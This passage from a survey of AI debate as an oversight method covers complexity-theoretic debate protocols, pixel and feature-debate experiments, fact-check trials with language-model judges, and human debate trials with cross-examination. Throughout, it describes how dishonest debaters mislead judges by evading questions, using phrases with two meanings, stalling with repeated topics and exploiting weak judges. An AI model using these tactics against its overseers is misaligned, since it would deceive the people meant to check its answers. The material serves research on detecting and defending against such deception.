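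The debaters also may not know how the judge reaches a verdict. Alice can write out the judge's computation only if both debaters know it, and nobody has a circuit for a human judge. A language model's computation can be written as a circuit. If its verdict took 2⁶⁰ gates, about a billion billion, and the debaters knew its weights, someone could check the verdict with 63 queries. But this would confirm only that the model reached that verdict, and the model might have judged badly.

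Human value judgements raise a different problem, because a step such as "this clause is fair to the tenant" can't be checked mechanically like a logic gate. The judge can look up what Alice wrote about the clause, but deciding whether she is right takes human judgement. In the 2023 protocol for human raters, the number of judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be too large to be practical. As Holland and colleagues restate the protocol, the judge takes 192*d*² log 100 samples of the disputed step, where *d* is 150 times *K*, and *K* measures how strongly small errors carry through to the final answer. Even if *K* is only 1, that comes to about 20 million judgements. This figure comes from a worst-case proof, and a practical version might need far fewer.

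### Reading a few random bits

Long before AI debate, complexity theorists studied debates in which the judge reads very little of the transcript. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, imagine a voter who has time to hear only a few sound bites of a debate between two candidates. They prove that if the candidates follow the right format, the voter can pick the sound bites at random and still almost certainly identify the winner. Formally, a judge who flips on the order of log *n* coins, where *n* is the length of the input, and reads a fixed number of bits of the debate can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

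Condon and colleagues count only the bits the judge reads from the debate and let the judge read the whole input, so their fixed number of bits does not contradict the minimum of log₂ *n* − 3 queries for a judge who tosses coins. On the parity question, their judge could count the ones in the input and ignore both debaters.

The proof starts from a game in which the players take turns setting *n* variables to true or false, and a formula then determines the winner. The judge doesn't have time to read all *n* moves, so in each round a player restates its answers to every challenge made so far, and the judge reads the last two messages. If they agree on a complete game, the judge scores it with the formula. If they don't, a player has stalled or denied earlier moves, so the judge picks a random earlier pair of consecutive messages and compares them with the last two.

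A player who stalls can appear to make progress in at most *n* − 1 of the rounds that the judge might pick. The rules therefore make the debate much longer than the game, which helps the honest side because the judge is more likely to pick a round that exposes the dishonest player. With 100 variables and 2,003 messages, the judge accepts a false claim less than 10 per cent of the time.

This judge still reads four whole messages. So that the judge can read only a few bits, the players write in an error-correcting code, which spreads each message over many bits so a false message differs from the true one in a large share of places. The player arguing for yes also adds a long proof, in a similar format, that the original judge would have accepted the debate.

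The judge needs the coins because a judge who always reads the same few bits can decide only the problems in P, which need no debate. Naming one place in a transcript of polynomial length takes about log *n* bits. The judge gets these bits from coin tosses in this system and from Bob in the pointing protocol. Because Bob points to the place to read, Alice can write in plain language, whereas a human judge could not understand random bits of a coded message.

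The coding also makes the debate longer. Restating all earlier moves roughly squares its length, and other steps add more. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* replaces the restatements with a code designed for two-way conversations over a noisy line. This makes the debate's length nearly proportional to the size of the original judge's circuit, and the judge still reads only a fixed number of bits.

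Drucker also reports that debates with a fixed number of turns can still decide the same problems when the judge reads only a fixed number of bits. Removing a turn, however, is believed to shrink the set of problems that a judge can decide.

*Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, 2026) considers a judge who reads the whole debate from start to finish but has only a fixed amount of memory, however long the input is. With a fixed number of coin tosses, this judge can still decide every problem in P, with as small a chance of error as the designer likes.

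### Doing without the second debater

In *Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues show that the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE while reading a fixed number of bits, even when the debater arguing for "no" makes random moves. Since the judge could make random moves too, this is close to having a single prover.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) propose dropping the second debater from AI oversight. They object that debate needs two equally able models and an incentive for one of them to be truthful, which may not exist in practice. They instead use doubly-efficient interactive proofs, in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the judge does far less work than the prover.

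The main obstacle is human judgement. A single prover can't handle every computation that relies on human answers, because the result may depend on every answer being right, and the judge would then have to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore restrict the problem, in part by requiring the computation to be robust, meaning that its result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the human answers change.

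*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the chance of catching a lie with one random check depends on how large a majority the debater, Alice, reports. A claim counts as true if a majority of 99 papers support it. If Alice says that 66 do and the claim is false, she must have misreported at least 17 of them, so checking one of the 66 at random has about a 1 in 4 chance of exposing her. If she says that 50 do, a single false report is enough to deceive the judge, and a random check may have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it.

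For robust computations, the cheapest protocol of Chen and colleagues works like this:

1. The prover lists every question that the computation puts to people, with the answers, and sends a short cryptographic fingerprint that prevents it from changing the list later.
2. It gives a short proof that the computation, run with these answers, produces the claimed result.
3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random, asks the prover to reveal them and checks them against human judgement.

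If ε is 1 per cent, the judge checks 200 answers, whether the list contains ten thousand or ten million. If more than 1 per cent of the answers are wrong, the judge has about a 13 per cent chance of missing all of them. Checking 500 answers reduces that to less than 1 per cent.

This protocol is an argument, which is secure only against provers that run in polynomial time and can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give proofs, which are secure against provers of unlimited power but are less efficient. In the table, *n* is the length of the input, ℓ is the number of human answers in the full computation and *D* is the depth of its circuit. The table omits factors for the security level and the length of each question. It also omits logarithmic factors, except in the number of rounds for a low-degree oracle.

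| Protocol | Rounds | Communication | Judge's computing time | Human answers checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof, questions independent of earlier answers | *D* | εℓ*D* + 1/ε | εℓ*D* + 1/ε + *n* | 1/ε |
| Proof, questions in *d* successive levels | *dD* | *d*(εℓ*D* + 1/ε) | *d*(εℓ*D* + 1/ε + *n*) | *d*/ε |
| Argument, robust computation | fixed number | 1/ε | 1/ε + *n* | 1/ε |
| Argument, low-degree oracle | log *n* | nearly constant | *n* | 1 |

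A computer can do most of the judge's work, so only the last column measures human effort. In the proofs, a designer can trade human effort against communication. For example, with a million independent questions, a circuit of depth 20 and ε at 1 per cent, people check about 100 answers and the communication is about 200,000 units, before the omitted factors are included. A computation that is robust at 1 per cent is also robust at 0.1 per cent, so the designer can use the smaller figure, which raises the checks to 1,000 but cuts the communication to about 21,000 units.

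The last row of the table drops robustness and instead requires that a low-degree polynomial can represent the source of the answers. Chen and colleagues point out that any database can be put in this form. A single check is then enough, but it is made at a random point of the polynomial, which usually isn't a question anyone could ask a person.

For human judgement, then, the proposal depends on robustness, and Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks have it. They suggest that asking several people the same question could provide it. But one of their examples is a legal contract in which every passage has to be correct, where repeating the question doesn't help. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and three people vote on each. Two false votes on the same clause can change the verdict, so ε has to be below 2 in 3,000, and the judge would have to make more than 3,000 checks,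 which is more than the number of votes. An opponent who could find the bad clause would only need to give the judge its number.

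## Limits on the evidence a debater may show

An opponent can point to a bad clause only if the judge can look at it. Often the source is hidden or too large for the judge to read, so the judge sees only the facts the debaters choose to reveal. A limit on those facts is separate from a limit on words, as in the story debates of Michael and colleagues, because a debater can write a page about one quoted line.

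### Four or six pixels

In 2018, Irving and colleagues tested a debate without words. Two programs saw a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard image collection, and took turns revealing one pixel at a time to the judge, a small neural network that could not see the rest of the image. The debate ended after the judge had seen four or six pixels in total. The programs could not misreport a pixel, but they could choose pixels that would mislead the judge.

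The judge first learned to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels, and it was right 48.2 per cent of the time with four pixels and 59.4 per cent with six. Irving and colleagues then froze the judge and did not train the debaters. Instead, before each move, the debaters tested 10,000 continuations on the judge and picked the most promising one.

One program always argued for the true digit, and the other, the liar, tried to make the judge favour a wrong one. In one version, the liar had to name its false digit before either program revealed a pixel (a rule called precommitment), and the judge compared only the two named digits. In the other, the liar named no digit and won if the judge favoured any wrong one.

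| Pixels | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, liar free to switch | Honest wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Suppose the digit is a 3 and each side may reveal two pixels. If the honest program's first pixel rules out an 8, a liar that hasn't committed to a digit can start steering the judge towards a 5. Two pixels are rarely enough to rule out all nine wrong digits. Once the liar has committed to an 8, the honest program can use both pixels to distinguish a 3 from an 8. Irving and colleagues still let the committed liar try all nine false digits on each image and counted a win if any of them worked, so commitment only stopped it from switching digits mid-debate.

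The tight limit on evidence hurt the honest side more when the liar could change its claim. Two extra pixels raised the honest side's win rate by 14.7 points against such a liar, but by only 3.7 points against one that had to commit to a claim.

Commitment also made the order of play matter less. The second player has an advantage because it can respond to its opponent's last pixel. With four pixels and an uncommitted liar, the honest program won 51.0 per cent of games when it moved first and 68.4 per cent when it moved second. With a committed liar, the figures were 83.8 and 86.7 per cent.

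The successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The judge was especially easy to convince that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a rule that debaters could reveal only pixels with some ink in them. The rule kept an honest debater from refuting a false 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 has a stroke.

### One pixel and unlimited talk

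Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a similar game with a photograph of a cat or a dog. The debaters could say anything and draw rectangles for the judge, but each could reveal only one pixel in the whole game.

When debaters can talk, revealing a single pixel can settle a dispute. If Alice falsely says that a pixel is green, Bob can reveal it and win, so the judge can believe her if he leaves it hidden. Suppose Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, and Bob, who is arguing that the image shows a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top and bottom of a thinner rectangle, and Bob has to lie again to explain why there is no green there. Irving and colleagues found it "extremely difficult to lie" in informal games, though they ran no formal experiment.

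Someone who played the game several times had a more mixed view. Whiskers are good evidence of a cat, but no single pixel can show that a photograph contains them. If a liar calls a light grey pixel medium grey, revealing the pixel proves very little. The debaters may also agree that a pixel is dark but disagree about whether it belongs to the nose or to dark chest fur. The judge then needs to know something about animals, and more pixels may not help.

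### A judge with patience for 2*N* facts

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* turns the pixel game into a mathematical model called feature debate. A world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The correct answer to the question is a number that depends on some of these features, such as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Both debaters know every feature. Each gives an answer, then they take turns revealing one feature at a time. The model excludes lies about features because an opponent could point out a lie and the judge could check it.

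The judge hears at most 2*N* facts, *N* from each debater. It starts with correct probabilities for every possible world and updates them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins, and the margin is the difference between the two answers' distances from that belief.

If the answer depends on at most *N* features, the honest debater can win by revealing all of them without any help. With *N* + 1 relevant features, that win is no longer guaranteed. For some questions the judge can end up certain of the wrong answer, and for others the error averages one half. Guaranteeing a correct answer here takes far more evidence than the logarithmic number of queries that was enough when Alice could write out a whole computation, because these debaters can only make claims about single features.

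The model includes three kinds of question on which debate does badly. The first kind is unfair to the honest debater. Suppose a ship has passed all ten of its safety tests, and the judge has to decide whether it did, believing that each test had an even chance of failing. The dishonest debater only has to talk about something irrelevant, such as the ship's paint. If the honest debater may reveal seven test results, the judge's belief that the ship passed them all rises only to 1 in 8. With nine results, it reaches 1 in 2.

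Some questions are too big for the limit. As a partial remedy, Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. In the ship debate, the honest side could say that seven results can't settle the matter. Irving and colleagues add that debate becomes useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can know anything.

Other questions keep the judge confused until the end. Suppose each of ten alarms had a 1 per cent chance of going off, all ten went off, and the judge must decide whether the number that did was odd. The judge starts at 9 per cent for "odd", jumps to 92 per cent on hearing of one alarm, falls to 7 per cent after the second and rises to 93 per cent after the third. It reasons correctly and is more than 90 per cent confident each time. A debater who dislikes the current belief can reveal another alarm,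 and one who likes it can reveal something irrelevant, so the last speaker can choose the verdict as long as any alarms remain hidden.

A dishonest debater can also stall by revealing an unlikely problem, for example that the ship's engineer has no certificate on file. The judge's belief that the ship is safe drops sharply, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal an equally unlikely explanation, that the certificate is in another port's records. Some problems take several facts to explain. If the honest case needs four facts and the dishonest debater raises five problems that each take three facts to explain, the honest debater needs 19 facts and the dishonest debater needs five. With a limit of ten facts each, the honest debater can make its case and answer two of the problems, which leaves three unanswered.

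In the model, if swapping the order of the speakers changes the result a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. If the judge's final belief is 0.3 with one order and 0.7 with the other, at least one of those beliefs must be off by 0.2 or more. By this test, the pixel game looks much worse with an uncommitted liar than with a committed one. The test can miss failures, as in the ship debate, where the judge reaches the same wrong belief whoever speaks first.

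### Independent evidence and partial facts

Debate does better in this model when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, like pros and cons. It helps to measure belief in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds in favour, because each fact then adds or subtracts a fixed amount. If *p*₀ is the judge's starting log-odds, the belief after a debate is

*p*₀ + (the *N* strongest facts for yes) − (the *N* strongest facts for no).

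Each side shows its strongest facts, so the order of speaking makes no difference. The remaining error is the strength of the unused facts for yes minus that of the unused facts for no.

Suppose the odds that a used car is reliable start out even. With logarithms to base 2, a fact of strength 1 in the car's favour doubles those odds. Five facts favour the car, with strengths 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1, and one fact of strength 5 counts against it. Together, the six facts give odds of 8 to 1 that the car is reliable.

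| Facts allowed per side | Log-odds | Judge's belief that the car is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 11% |
| 2 | −1 | 33% |
| 3 | +1 | 67% |
| 4 | +2 | 80% |
| 5 | +3 | 89% |

A tight limit on evidence favours a debater with one striking fact over a debater with many modest ones, so whether it helps the honest debater depends on which kind of evidence they have.

If debaters reveal their strongest facts first, the judge can sometimes stop early without changing the winner. For example, if the debate favours the car after three rounds and the opponent's latest fact had no strength, the opponent's later facts can't have any either, so the judge can stop. This reasoning fails if a debater saves its best fact for last.

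In another version of the model, each message reveals only one binary digit of a feature. The first digit shows whether the value is in the upper or lower half of its range, the second shows which quarter it is in, and so on. If the answer can vary by at most *L*, and the first feature accounts for at most half of this, the second for a quarter, the third for an eighth and so on, then the error after *N* rounds is at most *L*/2^⌊√*N*⌋, where ⌊√*N*⌋ is the square root of *N* rounded down. For *L* = 1, the error is at most 1/8 after nine rounds and about 1/1,000 after a hundred. The judge can therefore be roughly right long before it has seen everything, provided that a few features matter much more than the rest.

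Real judges rarely start with correct probabilities, and real debaters do more than list facts. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* says the most promising addition to the model is to let debaters make broader claims that bind them. Such claims could help for the same reason that talk helped in the cat-and-dog game.

### The pixel game with a consultant

The 2018 experiment compared debate only with random pixels, so it could not show whether the honest side's gain came from having an opponent or from having someone who knew the image choose some of the evidence. In 2026 a new version of the game, posted on an online forum, added a consultant. Its images were digits, clothing (FashionMNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The experimenters also used a "whitened" copy of each set, processed to remove the simple statistical differences between classes.

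Each image was divided into 36 cells, and the judge saw only four. In consultancy, the consultant named a class and chose all four cells. In debate, a proposer named a class and chose two cells, and a critic chose the other two to undermine the proposer's claim. The consultant and the proposer could name whichever class they expected to score best with the judge, rather than being assigned one at random. The main measure was how often they named the right class.

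The first judge had trained on random cells and did not adapt to the game. The table gives results for perfect play, with the debaters taking turns to show one cell at a time. The second column averages the judge's verdicts over all 58,905 possible sets of four cells, so it involves no strategy.

| Images | Average over all sets of cells | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
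| MNIST, whitened | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| FashionMNIST | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

Debate beat consultancy on every set of images, by up to 23 points. A strong consultant searched the possible combinations of cells for the rare four that would fool the judge, and accuracy fell as it compared more options. A critic that controlled half the cells prevented most of this. But debate beat the plain average on only three of the six image sets, each time by less than two points. The experimenters concluded that the critic mainly stops the proposer from exploiting the judge. They added that the average does well only because random cells of an image are informative, whereas random lines from a book would seldom answer a question about it.

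The advantage over consultancy disappeared once the judge trained on the evidence that each protocol produced. On MNIST, when the judge could also see which class the proposer had named, consultancy scored 94.4 per cent, two-turn debates between 93.3 and 94.1 per cent, and four-turn debates 88 to 89 per cent. The experimenters had no clear explanation for the drop at four turns. One possible cause is that the search was no longer exhaustive, since players in four-turn debates considered only six cells at each turn. With the untrained judge and an exhaustive search, two and four turns gave almost the same results.

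They also tested whether a little argument would help by letting the players attach a one-bit message to each cell. Accuracy barely changed, and the messages mostly repeated the class that the proposer had already named. But one bit carries much less information than the talk in the cat-and-dog game, and the judges were small image classifiers. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate improved on consultancy in code, logic and mathematics, but only when the judge was above a certain level of capability. The image judges may have been too weak to benefit from an opponent.

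### When the critic has to commit

The 2026 experiment also varied when the critic had to name a class of its own. These are the results for two-turn debates on MNIST, with a trained judge that saw the cells but not the named classes.

| When the critic names a class | Judge accuracy | Proposer names the right class |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Before any cells appear | 58.4% | 93.8% |
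| After all the cells appear | 87.8% | 88.1% |

Early commitment helped the honest side a great deal in 2018, when the liar had to pick a wrong digit and there was always something to dispute. In 2026 the critic could name the same class as the proposer, and this was its best choice if every rival class would lose. Neither player then had any reason to care which cells the judge saw, so early commitment left the judge with almost useless evidence. The proposer was still usually right, but the judge could not confirm it.

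The experimenters recommend that the critic commit last, so that it must still defend an alternative but can't prevent the debate by agreeing in advance. Their results are stronger evidence against early commitment than for this rule, because a critic that never named a class did better on both measures. When the judge could see the named classes, all three rules scored about the same.

Forcing the two sides to give different answers would also restore the dispute. That is easy when the answer is one of ten digits, but for an open question someone would have to decide whether two differently worded answers differ in meaning.

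### A few fact-checks

Another experiment, posted on a forum in 2026, found that allowing a judge a small number of fact checks made its decisions worse. The experimenter had a language model write page-long descriptions of three fictional continents and 106 questions about them, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B read the description and debated each question three times, for a total of 318 three-round debates.

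The judge was either the same 70B model or a smaller 8B one. It could not see the description, but it could ask a separate model that had the description whether the text supported a particular assertion from the debate. That model was to answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Checks allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
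| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

For the larger judge, two checks raised the number of dishonest wins from about 6 to 30 out of 318, an increase too large to be explained by chance. The smaller judge's rise with a single check could easily be chance. With 20 checks there were no dishonest wins, but in only 39 debates. If the true rate were still 5.3 per cent, that would happen about 12 per cent of the time, so it is weak evidence that many checks solve the problem.

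The experimenter read the debates that the judges got right without checks but wrong with them, and found two main causes of the errors. In about 60 per cent of the larger judge's cases, the checking model wrongly rejected a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater. In one case, a judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a fine "without dispute". The text reported the payment and did not mention a dispute, so the checking model should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no". In about 80 per cent of the smaller judge's cases, the judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, and trusted that debater more when the statement was confirmed.

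A better checking model would remove the first cause, which has little to do with the number of checks, but it might not remove the whole effect. If correct replies had prevented 60 per cent of the larger judge's new mistakes, the dishonest side would still have won roughly 4 or 5 per cent of debates with two checks, more than double the rate with none.

The second cause is that the smaller judge treated a confirmed statement as a sign of honesty, and with only one or two checks it had little other evidence to weigh against that statement. The Bayesian judge in feature debate would never make this reasoning error. It gives an irrelevant fact no weight, so learning one more true fact about a finished debate can't make it do worse on average. People may well make the same error as the smaller judge, though this experiment did not include any people.

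The larger judge was already right 98 per cent of the time without checks, so checks could hardly improve its accuracy. The debates also ended before any checking began, so a debater never had to respond when a check exposed a lie. The judge chose what to check, although it had the least information about the continent. In the cat-and-dog game, the choice is made by the opponent, who has seen the photograph and knows which claim is false.

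## Short messages, ambiguity and cross-examination

A debater who knows which of an opponent's claims is false can point the judge to it only if the claim has a definite meaning. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates between people that a team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019, in which the team found it hard to ensure that claims were this definite. The debaters understood the physics questions and the judges didn't, so the debaters could stand in for AI systems that know more than their supervisors.

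The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but tricky puzzles that need little mathematics. In one of them, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the judge has to decide whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the cube melts. (It stays the same, because a floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, and the melted ice weighs as much as the cube did.)

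The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. It chose this high target because it wanted rules that gave honesty a clear and systematic advantage, and because a high target was quicker to test than a small statistical edge.

### Free text and evasion

In the first debates, the two sides took turns writing messages of up to 350 characters, or about 60 words, with no rules on content. The first judges were online workers, who tended to rush. Later judges were very able and motivated, could question the debaters, and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still didn't work reliably, so a lack of reading time can't have been the only problem.

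One cause was that debaters did not have to answer each other's questions. In a debate about a floating iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still be the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, asked for clarification and added a new question. The honest debater then had to use another turn on the old question, and the judge had to keep track of both. Judges lost track of which objections a debater had answered, and in many debates the two debaters ended up repeating their most persuasive points.

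Dishonest debaters also won by choosing a misleading framework for breaking the problem down, in which claims that were each true led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters who spent the debate attacking that framework seemed to do worse than those who presented their own case.

Barnes explained in a 2021 interview with podcast host Daniel Filan that a more careful judge would not have solved this. If two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake, a listener who doesn't know the subject can't tell which accusation to pursue. The physicists can tell, so the rules have to use their knowledge.

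### One claim at a time

The team replaced free text with rules that narrow the dispute in every round:

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. Each argument has two to four supporting claims and fits in 250 characters, including the claim it supports.
2. Both then write objections to the other's argument, again in up to 250 characters.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
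4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round.
5. When no challenged objections remain, or the debate reaches its maximum number of rounds, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

A debater can no longer ignore an objection, and neither side gains from speaking last. A round contains at most 1,000 characters, or about 170 words, so an ordinary reader could read ten rounds in less than ten minutes. The judge reads earlier rounds only for context.

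The team hadn't decided who should pick the objection in step 4. It let the dishonest debater pick, because rules that work in that case should also work in easier ones.

Narrowing the dispute made it harder to rebut a misleading conclusion drawn from true claims, since the honest debater had to pick one claim to attack and none was false. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano therefore added to every round the question of which answer that round's claims support. The honest debater can make that question the subject of the next round.

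### A phrase with two meanings

The short messages created a new problem. In another iceberg debate, the dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from a bubble in the ice, the iceberg sinks lower, "its displacement increases", and the water spills over the edge of the tub. Displacement is the volume of water an object pushes aside.

"The iceberg" has two meanings here. If it means only the ice, its displacement does increase, because more ice is now below the waterline. But this ice takes up room that the air took up before, so the water level doesn't change. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill over, but there is no increase.

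The argument depends on both meanings of the phrase. If the honest debater disputes the increase, the dishonest debater says the phrase meant the ice alone, and if the honest debater disputes the spill, the dishonest debater says it meant the ice and the air. Each defence looks sound to a judge who concentrates on one round.

Barnes and colleagues suggest that the honest debater point out the switch by explaining how the opponent used the phrase earlier and how they are defending it now. In practice, such replies didn't work reliably. The suggested reply also takes about 220 characters, nearly the whole allowance for a message, while "its displacement increases" takes 26. A tight length limit therefore favours the side that benefits from a vague phrase, since explaining a double meaning takes more space than using one.

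A rule that ambiguous arguments lose would not help, because at 250 characters the honest debater's arguments are ambiguous too. Even a simple term like "displacement" could refer to the volume of an iceberg under water or to the effect of its weight, and it could include the air the iceberg pushes aside as well as the water. Barnes and colleagues expected the problem to get much worse with concepts less familiar to the judge.

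### States too large to describe

The halving protocol has a problem similar to the iceberg problem. Alice has to give the computer's state at the midpoint of a disputed computation, but if the memory holds 2¹⁰⁰ bits, she can give only a loose description that fits many exact states.

Bob can handle this in the first round, when the start and the claimed result are both exact. In the version that Barnes and colleagues describe, only one midpoint follows from the start and only one leads to Alice's false result, and these two midpoints differ in at least one bit. Bob asks Alice for that bit. Either answer contradicts one of the midpoints, so he knows which half to dispute.

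After a few rounds, both ends of the disputed stretch are loose descriptions as well. One reading of Alice's midpoint may make the first half correct, and another the second half. No single reading makes both halves correct, but Bob has to choose a half before Alice chooses a reading. He could ask for more bits, but there may be exponentially many readings, and he can't rule them all out in a debate short enough for the judge to read.

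### Asking a saved copy

Cross-examination prevents debaters from waiting until later in the debate to decide what an ambiguous statement meant. Under the 2020 rules, a debater can replace an argument with a question of up to 200 characters about something the opponent wrote earlier. A copy of the opponent, saved just after it wrote those words, answers in up to 200 characters.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, although there are four. It counts three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10", without saying whether the second range includes 5. If it does, the count of two is correct, but 5 is counted twice. If it doesn't, the second range contains only one prime, 7. The honest debater asks a copy of its opponent to define the range using < and >. The copy excludes 5, so the honest debater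 disputes the count of two. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have disputed the addition.

A copy that can't tell which meaning is safer could choose one at random, but the honest debater may repeat the question about ten times and show the judge any of the answers. If the copy is equally likely to choose either meaning each time, ten answers will include both meanings 99.8 per cent of the time. A copy could also refuse to answer clearly, but the honest debater can then quote the refusal whenever the opponent tries to rely on the claim.

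Ten questions and answers can total 4,000 characters, but the judge reads only the 400 characters of the chosen exchange, which is 150 more than in the argument it replaces.

Barnes told Filan that the idea grew out of a simpler plan, in which debaters would write down in advance every claim they might need. That list would be impossibly long, because an opponent can ask about anything. Saving a copy of the debater achieves the same commitment without a list, because the copy's answers fix what the debater meant. Barnes and colleagues credit a conversation with Chelsea Voss for the idea.

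Being able to choose among answers can also help a dishonest debater. Suppose an honest copy misreads a difficult question 5 per cent of the time. Ten tries would then give the dishonest debater an apparent contradiction in 40 per cent of cases. Three tries would reduce this to 14 per cent, but a liar who answers by coin toss would then escape detection a quarter of the time. Raising the limit on tries therefore catches more liars but also makes more honest debaters look inconsistent.

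Barnes and colleagues also worried that training might never settle down. A dishonest debater does best if its copies all give the same answers and its opponent can't predict them, but the opponent may be a copy of the same model. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which teammates lose if they choose different moves and have no private way to agree. They think this game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither team would want to change.

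### From PSPACE to NEXP

Cross-examination extends the class of problems that debate can decide in theory from PSPACE to NEXP, where a "yes" answer may need an exponentially long proof. Suppose Alice claims that such a proof exists, and that checking it takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps and 2¹⁰⁰ memory cells. We can write the whole check as a table, with a row for each step and a column for each cell. The first row contains the question and the proof, and the last row shows whether the check accepted. Each entry below the first row depends only on the three nearest entries in the row above.

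Nobody could write out this table, but Alice can commit to it if the judge questions saved copies of her about single entries. An entry's position consists of two numbers of at most 31 digits each, which fits easily in a 200-character question. The debate then works like this:

1. Bob names an entry that, he says, doesn't follow from the three above it.
2. The judge gets the values of these four entries from separate copies of Alice, all saved before Bob spoke.
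3. The judge checks whether the four values obey the computer's rules.

If Alice's claim is true, she can have a correct table in mind, and her copies' answers will pass every check. If it is false, her copies' answers must misstate the question, break a rule somewhere or give a last row that doesn't accept, and Bob wins by pointing to the place where this happens.

Each copy must know only one position, so that it can't tell what the other copies have to match. If Alice heard Bob's challenge and supplied the four values herself, she could make up four that agree with each other.

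She can't reliably hide an error by having the copies answer at random. Bob can treat the most likely value of each entry as her table and look for an error there. If the judge asks for each of the four values ten times, the chance that the answers neither contradict each other nor reveal the error is at most 4 in 1,024.

Bob has to know how Alice's copies would answer, because he can't search such a large table by asking questions. Barnes and colleagues assume he does because both debaters are copies of one model. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor had already proved the NEXP result in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* (1995), for games in which only the player arguing for "yes" forgets earlier exchanges. Feigenbaum reports that the games reach coNEXP, the class where "no" answers have exponentially long proofs, if only the player arguing for "no" forgets. When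 both players forget, as when each debater may question copies of the other, the known upper and lower bounds on the games' power almost match.

*Weak HCH accesses EXP*, a 2020 list that ranks AI safety proposals by the complexity class they can reach in theory, puts debate at PSPACE and debate with cross-examination at NEXP. According to an earlier version, *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a proposal reaches a class if, for every problem in it, the human can follow some fast procedure that makes the correct answer the model's optimal one. The human may still be unable to check that answer, and Bob needs unlimited computing power to be sure of finding the bad entry.

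Brown-Cohen and colleagues need saved copies only when the record of Alice's computation is too long for her to write out in full for Bob to inspect.

### Stalling and the price of another round

Someone has to decide which claim the debate turns to next. If the rules pick a debater at random to decide, the dishonest debater can repeat the same question whenever it is picked. Barnes and Christiano call this looping, and it can keep a debate from ever reaching a claim that the judge can assess.

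Suppose the honest debater needs ten narrowing steps to reach a flaw, and each repeated question sends the debate back to the start. The honest debater then has to win the random choice ten times in a row, which takes 2,046 rounds on average. If the debate ends after 20 rounds, the honest debater will reach the flaw less than 1 per cent of the time.

The proposed remedy is to make a debater give up a small part of its score to choose the next topic. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they would do this. If neither would, the debate ends. If only one would, that debater loses the points and chooses the topic. If both would, one is picked at random.

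Suppose a debater gains 100 points for winning and loses two for each choice. An honest debater who reaches the flaw in ten steps loses 20 points but gains 100 for winning. A dishonest debater who stalls for 50 rounds loses 100 points and has no flaw to show. Barnes told Filan that the penalty matters because a dishonest debater who can always force a draw is as much of a problem as one who can win. The method is unusable if most debates end in draws.

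The penalty for each choice has to suit the length of the argument. If each choice deducted 15 points, the same ten steps would lose the honest debater 150 points, more than a win earns, so the debater would do better to leave the lie unchallenged. A high penalty therefore works like a tight limit on rounds and protects flaws deep in an argument. The rule also assumes that the honest debater knows which steps to question, but in an obfuscated argument the debater doesn't know this.

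### Trying the rules on people

Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so the team looked for substitutes, one of which is backtracking. When an answer about an earlier statement surprises the opponent, the debaters return to the round where the statement appeared, settle what it meant and replay the debate from there. This requires debaters to act in good faith, because one who expects to lose could keep going back.

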